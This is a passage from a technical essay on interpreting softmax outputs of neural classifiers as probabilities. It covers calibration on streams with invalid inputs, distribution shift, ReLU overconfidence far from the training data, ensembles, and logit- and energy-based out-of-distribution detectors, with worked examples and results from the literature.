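The rising error against P(k|x) was predictable before training. The networks never received a point from the withheld class, and their training data did not depend on how common that class was. The trained classes were equally common in every version, so all five networks had the same target, P(k|x,s). Changing the share of the withheld class changed only the P(k|x) with which Nakjai and colleagues compared the outputs.

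The simulation measures how close a small network came to its target. An error of 0.0017 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.04 between an output and P(k|x,s), while the largest error against P(k|x) corresponds to about 0.43. When the withheld class was rare, the two readings were nearly indistinguishable. When its share was 0.10, the output for class 0 was closer to P(k|x), with an error of 0.0011 compared with 0.0024 for P(k|x,s), because the network's inaccuracy was larger than the difference between the two probabilities.

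The errors against P(k|x) are large, even though all of the test points came from trained classes, because the withheld class overlaps the trained ones. With a share of 0.94, the withheld class accounts for about two thirds of the inputs even at (0, 0), the centre of class 0, where P(0|x,s) is above 0.99 and P(0|x) is 0.33. If Nakjai and colleagues had put the withheld class far away, the two probabilities would have been almost equal at every test point, and the comparison could not have supported one reading over the other.

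The overlap also made the task easier than recognising photographs. The trained classes produce points near (4.5, 6) about 40% as densely as they do near their own centres, so the network had plenty of examples there to learn P(k|x,s) from. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses may have no training example that resembles a teapot, and the simulation gives no evidence about the outputs for an input like that.

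The simulation is still a useful demonstration because a reader can check every probability in it. But the main reason to read softmax outputs as P(k|x,s) is the mathematics of the loss, which does not depend on the simulation.

### Calibration on a mixed stream

A network can be perfectly calibrated on valid inputs and overconfident in use. Consider all the inputs that receive a confidence of p. If the network is calibrated on valid inputs, it is right on a share p of the valid ones. It is wrong on every invalid one, since it always names a trained class. So

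accuracy at confidence p = p × (share of valid inputs at confidence p)

With a confidence of 0.80 and a quarter of these inputs invalid, the accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

The share in this formula is the one at that particular confidence, which can differ from the share in the whole stream. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats test images as draws from a mixture of two distributions, one of them the training distribution. We can treat valid and invalid inputs in the same way. Let π be the invalid share of the stream, and let f(p) and g(p) be the shares of valid and invalid inputs, respectively, that receive confidence p. Bayes' rule gives

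share of valid inputs at confidence p = (1 − π) f(p) / ((1 − π) f(p) + π g(p))

In the following invented stream of 1,000 inputs, 200 are invalid and the network is calibrated on the other 800.

| Confidence | Valid inputs | Invalid inputs | Share valid | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 20 | 0.95 | 380 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 240 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 80 | 0.56 | 50 | 0.28 |

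The predictions at 0.95 remain fairly trustworthy because few invalid inputs receive such high confidence, but those at 0.50 are right little more than a quarter of the time. The damage from invalid inputs therefore depends on how confident the network is on them, which has to be measured in experiments because it can't be derived from the formula.

The formula gives the total calibration error. Invalid inputs never raise the accuracy, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign and don't cancel. Each invalid input adds its whole confidence to the sum of the gaps, so the expected calibration error is the invalid share of the stream times the average confidence on invalid inputs. In the table, this is 0.20 × 0.695, or 0.139.

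The calibration error from invalid inputs has a lower limit, because the confidence of a softmax with K classes can't fall below 1/K. With three classes and 20% invalid inputs, a network that is calibrated on valid inputs has an error of at least 0.067, even if it gives every class equal probability on each invalid input. With 1,000 classes, the limit is only 0.0002, so a large classifier could in principle be nearly calibrated on the same mix of inputs.

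Invalid inputs can also make an underconfident network seem calibrated, as harder photographs did for some newer image networks. A network that is right on 90% of the valid inputs it gives a confidence of 0.80 is underconfident. If one in nine of all its inputs at that confidence is invalid, and invalid inputs count as errors, its accuracy there drops to 80% and matches its confidence.

One could also recalibrate the network on the mixed stream, for example by reporting 0.60 whenever its confidence is 0.80. That number would be correct for that stream, but if the number of invalid inputs at that confidence halved, the accuracy would rise to 0.69 and 0.60 would be too low. This recalibration also would not separate the dogs from the teapots, since both would receive 0.60. Separating them requires an estimate of P(s|x) for each input, which a detector or an added class may provide.

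### Two meanings of "valid"

So far, "valid" has meant that an input's true class is one of the trained classes. Many papers use a different criterion, which is whether the input came from the training distribution. The two criteria usually give the same result for a teapot, but they differ for a pencil sketch of a cat given to a network trained on photographs. The sketch did not come from the training distribution, but its true class, cat, is one of the trained classes.

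*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls a change in the inputs "covariate shift" and the appearance of new classes "semantic shift". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also requires, for covariate shift, that the probability of each label for a given input stay the same. Every training example has a trained class, so an input from the training distribution is always valid in the sense of this section's formula. As the sketch shows, a valid input can also come from outside the training distribution.

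Let d mean that the input came from the training distribution. A cat can be a cat without d, so the term that vanished from the product formula comes back:

P(k|x) = P(k|x,d) × P(d|x) + P(k|x, not d) × P(not d|x)

Suppose that among inputs with a certain grey outline, 10% are faded photographs from the training distribution and 90% are drawings from elsewhere. Cats make up 70% of the photographs and 60% of the drawings. The probability of a cat is then 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.61. Someone who counted only the cats in photographs would get 0.07 and reject a picture that is probably a cat.

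Meinke and Hein (2019) build a classifier on this two-term formula in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. They use a softmax for P(k|x,d). They acknowledge that class probabilities might seem strange for inputs from outside the training distribution. They expect such inputs to come mostly from other classes, so they set P(k|x, not d) to 1/K for each of the K trained classes.

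*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula and gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about the weather. The chatbot's training data teaches it to tell kinds of weather question apart, but not how to label anything else a user might type. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities minimize the worst-case loss on those other inputs. With cross-entropy and three classes, equal probabilities give a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever the true label is. Any other probabilities put some class below one third, and if that class is the true one, the loss is higher.

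The table applies both formulas to the blurred brown shape, with outputs of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 and an assumed validity probability of 0.20 under either meaning.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Product formula | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Two terms, with equal probabilities outside | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

As Meinke and Hein point out, their correction leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but the ratios between their probabilities do change. A dog is 18 times as likely as a cat under the product formula, but only 1.6 times as likely if the classes are equally probable outside the training distribution. For an obvious teapot, the product formula gives every class a probability near zero, while the two-term version gives each about one third. One third is false as the probability that a teapot is a dog,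 and is better understood as a signal that a classifier without a "none of these" output has no useful information. For the sketch of a cat, equal probabilities may be too pessimistic, since a network trained on photographs might recognise it.

### Which condition training supports

The loss is an average over the training distribution, so strictly it supports reading the outputs only as P(k|x,d). Reading them as P(k|x,s) also assumes that valid inputs from elsewhere have the same class probabilities as training inputs that look identical. The strict definition of covariate shift includes this requirement.

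The assumption is sometimes false. At the stable full of horses from the earlier example, every photograph is valid, but a blurred brown shape is much more likely to be a horse than the same shape was in training. Bridle's condition also covered this case, since he required the words to be both known and equally likely. The simulation could not distinguish between s and d because the trained classes had the same clouds and relative frequencies in training and testing.

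Even when the assumption is true, the output for a sketch may be far from P(cat|x,s), because the network's training data contained no sketches.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes the view that networks should handle every covariate shift, so detectors should look only for new classes. The paper argues instead that some shifts make the task ill-posed even though the classes stay the same, and that it is better to discard those predictions. This is convincing for a photograph so damaged that nobody could tell a cat from a dog, but less so for a clear sketch, which a better network could learn to classify. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between the two kinds of shift.

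The choice affects what a detector's result means. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested common detectors on images that differ from ImageNet's training photographs, and measured how often each detector rated a shifted image as more foreign than an ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%. Most detectors scored only 54% to 59% on ImageNet-V2 and on GenImage, a collection of AI-generated pictures. On larger shifts, the best detectors scored 85% to 87%.

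A low score on ImageNet-V2 is not a failure if the detector is meant to find objects outside the trained classes, because every image in that collection belongs to a trained class. It is a serious problem if the detector is meant to warn users when accuracy may be lower than in testing, because networks make more mistakes on ImageNet-V2 and these detectors would give almost no warning.

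## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

For some inputs, such as a teapot shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, P(k|x,s) has no definite value, so the softmax output can't be an accurate or inaccurate estimate of it.

### When the class probability is undetermined

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a valid picture x shows a dog is

P(dog|x,s) = P(x|dog) P(dog) / Σ P(x|i) P(i)

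where the sum runs over cat, dog and horse. If none of these animals ever produces the picture, as with a sharp photograph of a teapot, the fraction is 0/0.

A freak accident could make a photograph of a dog look like anything. Suppose dogs produce x once in 10^15 photographs, cats once in 10^16 and horses never, and that the classes are equally common. P(dog|x,s) is then 10/11, or 0.91. But a training set of a million photographs would almost certainly contain nothing like x, so training could not move the output towards 0.91. The output would depend on how the network extrapolates from its training examples to inputs unlike any of them. *Radial Prediction Layers* (Herta and Voigt, 2019) calls an input "novel" if the probability of drawing it as a training example is approximately zero.

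Some invalid inputs look like valid ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran them on letters. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which resembles a 1. Almost every digit with that shape is a 1, so P(1|x,s) is well defined and close to one. A confident output is an accurate estimate of that probability, even though the picture shows a letter.

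Many photographs fall between these extremes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, although each is officially labelled as one of them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The images resemble trained classes closely enough to have passed a human check, but most can still be told apart from them. When the researchers added the correct names for these images to the class list of a network that matches images with captions, it rejected 94% of them at a threshold that kept 95% of the valid images.

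*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) provides direct evidence that ordinary training does little to constrain outputs on inputs unlike the training data. Hein et al. trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another on the same photographs plus noise images, with a penalty for any confidence above one tenth on the noise or on slightly altered versions of it. The table gives average confidence.

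| Input | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The two networks had similar error rates on CIFAR-10, 8.87% and 8.44%, so testing them only on familiar classes would give no reason to expect confidences of 0.825 and 0.100 on the same kind of noise. The penalty also lowered confidence on house numbers, which neither network had seen in training, but it had almost no effect on other photographs.

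### ReLU networks far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs.

Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence of such a network approaches one along almost every direction away from the origin. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + b_k, where v_k is a fixed list of slopes and b_k is a constant. The gap between two logits changes linearly with α. If one class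 has the largest value of v_k · x, its lead grows without limit and its softmax output tends to one.

The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Even then, two classes can tie for the largest value along a few exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every direction rather than all of them. It covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, but not transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

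A small network with one input and two classes shows both the result and the condition on the slopes. Suppose all its training inputs lie between −1 and 3, and it has learned these logits:

a_dog = 2 max(0, x) − 1.5 max(0, x − 2)

a_cat = 1

| Input x | Dog logit | Cat logit | Top class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 1 | Cat | 0.731 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | Cat | 0.731 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Dog | 0.731 |
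| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | Dog | 0.971 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | Dog | 0.999 |
| 100 | 53 | 1 | Dog | 1.000 |

Above x = 2 the gap between the logits is 0.5x + 2, so confidence approaches 1 as x increases far beyond the last training example. Below x = 0 both logits are constant, so confidence stays at 0.731. The theorem does not apply there because the logits have equal slopes, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

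Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence as x grows. With a temperature of 5, the confidence at x = 20 falls from 0.99999 to 0.92, but at x = 100 it is again above 0.9999.

Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network needed a median factor of 8.1, which takes most pixels outside the permitted range. But after the researchers clipped the pixels back into range, the network still had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the images. Training with noise raised the median factor to 45.3 and cut the share of overconfident clipped images to 3.4%. It could not stop confidence from growing as the images were scaled up, because that growth comes from the architecture.

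High confidence far from the data can be correct. Suppose the inputs for cats and dogs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and 1, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds of a dog are then 2x, so a valid input at x = 30 is almost certainly a dog. But if the cat curve were only 10% wider, it would extend further in both directions, and a valid input at x = 30 would almost certainly be a cat. A hundred training examples per class would often be too few to detect the difference.

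Other architectures extrapolate differently. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. Far from all these examples, every logit is near zero, so the softmax outputs are near 1/K for K classes, as Hein and colleagues also prove. Near-equal outputs are more useful as a warning than near-certainty, but they too reflect the network's design rather than evidence about distant inputs.

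### Confidence as a ranking

A network's confidence, its largest softmax output, can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even if it is useless as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using it for this purpose and measured its success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

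| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Average confidence on it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on random noise, but its AUROC for separating real digits from noise was 90% because its confidence on real digits was usually higher. A user could therefore catch much of the noise by rejecting every input with confidence below a threshold such as 0.97, without treating that threshold as a probability.

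The network trained on newspaper text labelled each word with its part of speech. Weblogs use the same parts of speech, so their words are valid inputs from a different distribution. An AUROC of 61% is therefore a weak result for detecting a new source of text, but it does not show that the network's labels or confidence were wrong.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used confidence to separate correct predictions from mistakes on inputs from the training classes. The AUROC was 97% for digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. Average confidence on the mistakes was still 86%, 80% and 66%, which they took as evidence that softmax outputs are misleading measures of confidence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a perfectly calibrated classifier could produce the same figures for digits. If its confidence were 0.86 on 12% of inputs and 1 on the rest, it would be wrong on 1.7% of all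 inputs, as theirs was, and its average confidence on those mistakes would be 86%. Their results on noise are stronger evidence, since no digit is the right answer for noise.

### The baseline in 2026

Researchers still use the largest softmax output as a baseline for detecting inputs unlike the training data, but other detectors usually beat it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a 50-layer ResNet, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. When they ranked the detectors for each network, the softmax baseline was among the lower ones on average.

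The familiar images were also split by whether the network classified them correctly. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's internal features are from those of training images, and GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Detector | Correct or misclassified | Correct or unfamiliar | Misclassified or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
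| Largest softmax output | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The softmax baseline's 67.70% is consistent with the objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, since a hard photograph from a familiar class, such as a dog, can lower confidence as much as an unfamiliar object, such as a teapot. GRAM distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether the familiar ones are classified correctly or not, but it is no better than chance at detecting misclassified images within the familiar classes.

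The best choice of detector depends on its use. A program that only needs to withhold wrong answers should reject the hard dog image along with the teapot. The softmax baseline is the best of the three detectors in the table for this purpose, because it scores highest in both columns that involve correct predictions. For a program that must report new kinds of object, the last column matters too.

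Krumpl and colleagues found that, on average across the 21 detectors, detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet, then declined slightly. They attribute the decline to training methods such as blending pairs of images, which make the network's internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more alike.

Detectors still accept many invalid images that closely resemble trained classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors and set each threshold to accept 95% of valid images. Even the best combination accepted 64.4% of their 655 invalid images. The softmax baseline was not the best detector for any of the eight classifiers. Good results on one kind of invalid image are also a poor guide to results on another. With one strong classifier, the best detector accepted 65.0% of the 655 images, compared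 with 16.9% for NINCO, an earlier collection of invalid images, and 1.2% for a collection of plants.

### Calibration as images degrade

A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so researchers can measure calibration on it even if the training set contained nothing similar. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels. They compared ordinary networks with several alternatives:

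- Temperature scaling used clean photographs to fit the temperature.
- An ensemble averaged the outputs of ten networks that started training from different random weights.
- Dropout switched off random parts of one network and averaged its outputs over many repetitions.
- Variational networks learned a range of plausible values for each weight, either throughout the network or only in its last layer.

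The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 damaged versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
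| Variational, whole network | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Variational, last layer | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Every method became less reliable as the damage increased. Temperature scaling helped compared with no correction, but its ECE was still 18% or more on a quarter of the damaged CIFAR-10 sets. On another task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% when Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input categories at random.

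The fitted temperature matches confidence to accuracy only on the photographs used to fit it. The network described earlier gave its first, second and third choices logits of 4, 2 and 0, and those choices were right 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time. The best temperature was 2, which gave a confidence of 0.665. If blur leaves the logits unchanged but the three choices are now right 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% of the time, the network's confidence is still 0.665, but the correct temperature is 4. Nobody can find that value from clean photographs, because it depends on how often the network is right on blurred ones.

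Real damage usually changes the logits too, and confidence often falls, but the fitting does not ensure that it falls by the same amount as accuracy. Hekler and colleagues tried three more flexible corrections on EVA, and all of them, like temperature scaling, worsened its calibration on the most heavily damaged images. Without correction, ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts, so networks also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident on damaged images.

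Roschewitz and colleagues partly corrected miscalibration on shifted data without using examples of the shift. They added unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. For single networks, this improved calibration across their shifted datasets, including medical scans that look nothing like the textures, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on ordinary test images. The textures probably lower confidence in general, which would explain both effects.

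### Whether ensembles or Bayesian networks solve the problem

A common response is to average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts instead of relying on one. The networks should give similar outputs where training examples constrain them, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere. When their outputs differ, averaging lowers the confidence. If one network gives an image of a teapot 0.98 for dog and another gives it 0.98 for cat, the average for each class is about 0.5.

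Ensembles help on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the outputs on unfamiliar letters became more evenly spread as they added networks, while dropout still gave some letters high confidence. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, ensembles performed best overall on heavily damaged images, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not produce the same gain, so the gain does not seem to come from size alone. Six years later, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of only three networks improved calibration under real shifts, and that those built from pretrained networks gave the best results overall.

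Other evidence looks contradictory. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rahaman and Thiery in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members. This can happen because an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, but its confidence can't exceed their average confidence. The ensemble's output for its top class is the average of its members' outputs for that class, and each of those is no larger than that member's own confidence. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet test, accuracy rose from 77.8% for one network to 81.3% for ten. If each member had been calibrated, with an average confidence of 77.8%, the ensemble would have been underconfident by at least 3.5 percentage points.

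This underconfidence can help when inputs shift and accuracy falls. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while fitting one temperature after averaging was better on ordinary data. Users therefore have to choose which kind of input to favour.

Averaging an ensemble's outputs lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs only if the members disagree, and nothing guarantees that they will. As an input moves far from the training data in one direction, each of five ReLU networks can approach certainty. The ensemble's confidence then approaches 0.6 if three networks predict dog and two predict cat, but it approaches 1 if all five predict dog.

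Bayesian neural networks have a more principled basis than averaging a handful of trained networks. They average over all settings of the weights, favoring those that fit the training data and the prior assumptions. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, the variational approximation did best on shifted digits but was hard to apply to larger problems. Applying it only to the last layer gave little or no improvement on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

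Herta and Voigt identify one reason a Bayesian neural network can be confident about an input unlike its training data. A common approximation treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the rest. Every network sampled under this approximation must still classify the training examples correctly, so the samples end up with nearly the same class boundaries and map a novel input to nearly the same place. On a simple problem with two-dimensional spirals, their network was sometimes confident about a point far from all the data, depending on its random starting weights.

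Even exact Bayesian averaging would not fully solve the problem. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that it assumes the true model is among the candidates, and that it may not be robust when the inputs change. If every candidate ends in a softmax over cat, dog and horse, their average can't assign any probability to "none of these" either. If digit classifiers all label the letter I as 1, their agreement gives no warning that the input is a letter, because 1 would be the correct label if it were a digit.

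Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90 were correct.

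## Whether the raw scores reveal if an input is valid

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might contain information about whether an input is valid. Nakjai and Katanyukul tried to recover this information with a method they call latent cognizance, which sums a function of the logits and treats a low total as a sign of an invalid input. The total helps detect some invalid inputs, but their argument doesn't establish that it follows P(s|x), the probability that the input is valid.

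### The latent cognizance argument

The argument begins with the softmax output as P(k|x,s). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(k|x,s) = P(k,s|x) / Σ P(i,s|x)

where P(k,s|x) is the probability that the input is valid and belongs to class k. For the blurred brown shape, these joint probabilities are 0.01 for cat, 0.18 for dog and 0.01 for horse. The softmax is also a fraction with a sum underneath, so a perfectly trained network satisfies

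exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_i) = P(k,s|x) / Σ P(i,s|x)

Because the two sides have the same form, Nakjai and Katanyukul assume that some function g turns every logit into a number proportional to the joint probability for its class:

g(a_k) ∝ P(k,s|x)

Adding over the classes then gives

Σ g(a_k) ∝ P(s|x)

The addition is correct, but the assumption about g does not follow from the equation before it. Two fractions can be equal even though their numerators differ, as 2/4 and 3/6 are. Equal fractions imply only that

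exp(a_k) = C(x) × P(k,s|x)

where C(x) is the same for every class but can differ from one input to the next. The sum of the exponentials is therefore C(x) × P(s|x), and it follows the validity probability only if C(x) stays roughly constant across inputs.

Cross-entropy does not keep C(x) constant across inputs. Adding any number c(x) to all the logits for an input multiplies C(x) by exp(c(x)) but leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged. The two networks in the table differ only in that network B adds 3 to every logit for the blurred shape.

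| | Blurred shape | Clear photograph of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Validity probability | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Softmax outputs of both networks | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| Logits of network A | −4.61, −1.71, −4.61 | −4.61, −0.04, −4.61 |
| Sum of exponentials, network A | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Logits of network B | −1.61, 1.29, −1.61 | −4.61, −0.04, −4.61 |
| Sum of exponentials, network B | 4.02 | 0.98 |

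Network A's sums equal the validity probabilities, while network B's sums rank the two pictures in the wrong order. Adding more photographs of cats, dogs and horses would not make the loss differ between the two networks.

The training data contains no invalid inputs. In the simulation with a withheld class, all five networks had the same training target, but the validity probability at the point between the trained classes ranged from 0.009 to 0.553. A score computed from the logits would be about the same in all five cases, so it can at best rank inputs by validity.

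Nakjai and Katanyukul nearly raised this objection. They observed that, under their interpretation, each logit is the logarithm of P(k|x,s) plus a term shared by all classes, and that P(k|x,s) alone is not enough to identify an invalid sign. They concluded that the theory needed more work.

### Whether a cubic function fits the argument

Nakjai and Katanyukul did not know the form of g, so they tried several functions, including a³. But the argument already restricts the choice. If g(a_k) is proportional to the joint probability, then for any two classes

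g(a_k) / g(a_j) = y_k / y_j = exp(a_k − a_j)

The required ratio is 2.72 for any two logits that differ by 1, but the ratio of their cubes is 8 for logits of 2 and 1, and 1.30 for logits of 12 and 11. Of these pairs, only 3.53 and 2.53 have cubes with the right ratio. A negative logit also has a negative cube, which can't be proportional to a probability. Katanyukul and Nakjai acknowledge that negative logits could cause trouble in practice, though these caused none in their experiment.

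Only multiples of the exponential give the right ratio for every pair of logits. If a cubic score detects invalid inputs well, that is a useful fact about the network, but it does not support the derivation.

### Tests on hand signs and ImageNet

Nakjai and Katanyukul first tested these scores on Thai finger spelling. They trained a 16-layer image network on 25 hand postures from nine signers, tested it on three other signers, and repeated this ten times with different splits. The invalid inputs were 1,122 images of other postures, including altered copies, all from one signer. The table gives the AUROC for separating valid signs from invalid ones.

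| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sum of cubes | 0.929 |
| Largest logit | 0.921 |
| Sum of exponentials | 0.920 |
| Largest softmax output | 0.879 |
| Largest logit minus the second largest | 0.847 |
| Sum of squares | 0.845 |
| Largest logit divided by the second largest | 0.740 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.726 |
| Plain sum of the logits | 0.419 |

The sum of exponentials did better than softmax confidence at distinguishing valid from invalid inputs, so the level of the logits was informative in this network. But the largest logit did just as well, and using it requires no theory about joint probabilities. The cubic's lead of about 0.01 is too small to mean much because every invalid image shows the same person's hands.

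Katanyukul and Nakjai then tried the method on AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They mixed 50,000 valid photographs with up to 108,000 photographs from 360 other classes. They added 15,000 "fooling" images, made by altering random noise until AlexNet gave a chosen class an output above 0.9. For comparison, they used OpenMax, an established method that compares an image's logits with typical values for each class.

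They scored each method by a measure of their own, Q1. It builds on the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the class "goldfish", precision is the share of images labelled goldfish that show one, and recall is the share of goldfish images that receive the label. Q1 is the average of two values, the mean F-score over the 1,000 trained classes and a single F-score for rejecting invalid images. Half of Q1 therefore depends on telling the trained classes apart, which AlexNet does rather badly by current standards.

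| Valid share of images | Exponential score | Cubic score | OpenMax | AlexNet without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0.578 | 0.566 | 0.553 | 0.253 |
| 50.0% | 0.575 | 0.535 | 0.579 | 0.231 |
| 33.3% | 0.591 | 0.539 | 0.602 | 0.197 |
| 28.8% | 0.595 | 0.542 | 0.606 | 0.186 |

The exponential score is about as good as OpenMax on this measure and much faster. It took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per image, compared with about one second for OpenMax, and didn't require the eleven hours of preparation that OpenMax did.

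However, both methods rejected more than half of the valid photographs. In the mix with 28.8% valid images, the exponential score rejected 27,749 of the 50,000 and OpenMax rejected 29,212. The exponential score also accepted 22,132 of the 108,000 photographs from other classes. Overall it sorted 71.2% of the images correctly, while a program that rejected everything would have sorted 71.1% correctly. This comparison is a little harsh, because Katanyukul and Nakjai had set the threshold to maximise Q1 rather than this figure. Even so, the Q1 of 0.595 overstates how well the score handled the trained classes. The F-score for rejection was about 0.8, which leaves an average of just under 0.4 for those classes.

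The fooling images are the best evidence for the method. In the same mix, the exponential score rejected all 15,000, although AlexNet had given each a softmax output above 0.9. But when Katanyukul and Nakjai altered real photographs instead of noise in the same way, the score was only modestly better than guessing, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.423, compared with 0.317 for a random classifier.

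The score also separated invalid photographs well from valid ones that AlexNet classified correctly, but much less well from valid ones that it misclassified. Katanyukul and Nakjai suggest that the score may be better for predicting mistakes of any kind than for detecting new classes. That seems right, and predicting mistakes is a more modest use than estimating P(s|x).

### Energy and the density of inputs

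Other researchers arrived at almost the same score by a different route. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T ln Σ exp(a_i / T)

With the recommended T = 1, the energy is minus the log-sum-exp. The logarithm preserves order, so a threshold on energy accepts the same inputs as the corresponding threshold on the exponential score.

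"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example of why the log-sum-exp of the logits might work better than softmax confidence. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 test image a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but the log-sum-exp was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

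"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compared softmax confidence with energy on six collections of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Switching from softmax confidence to energy reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 80.4% to 73.6% for a CIFAR-100 network. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell for house numbers and textures, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the measure.

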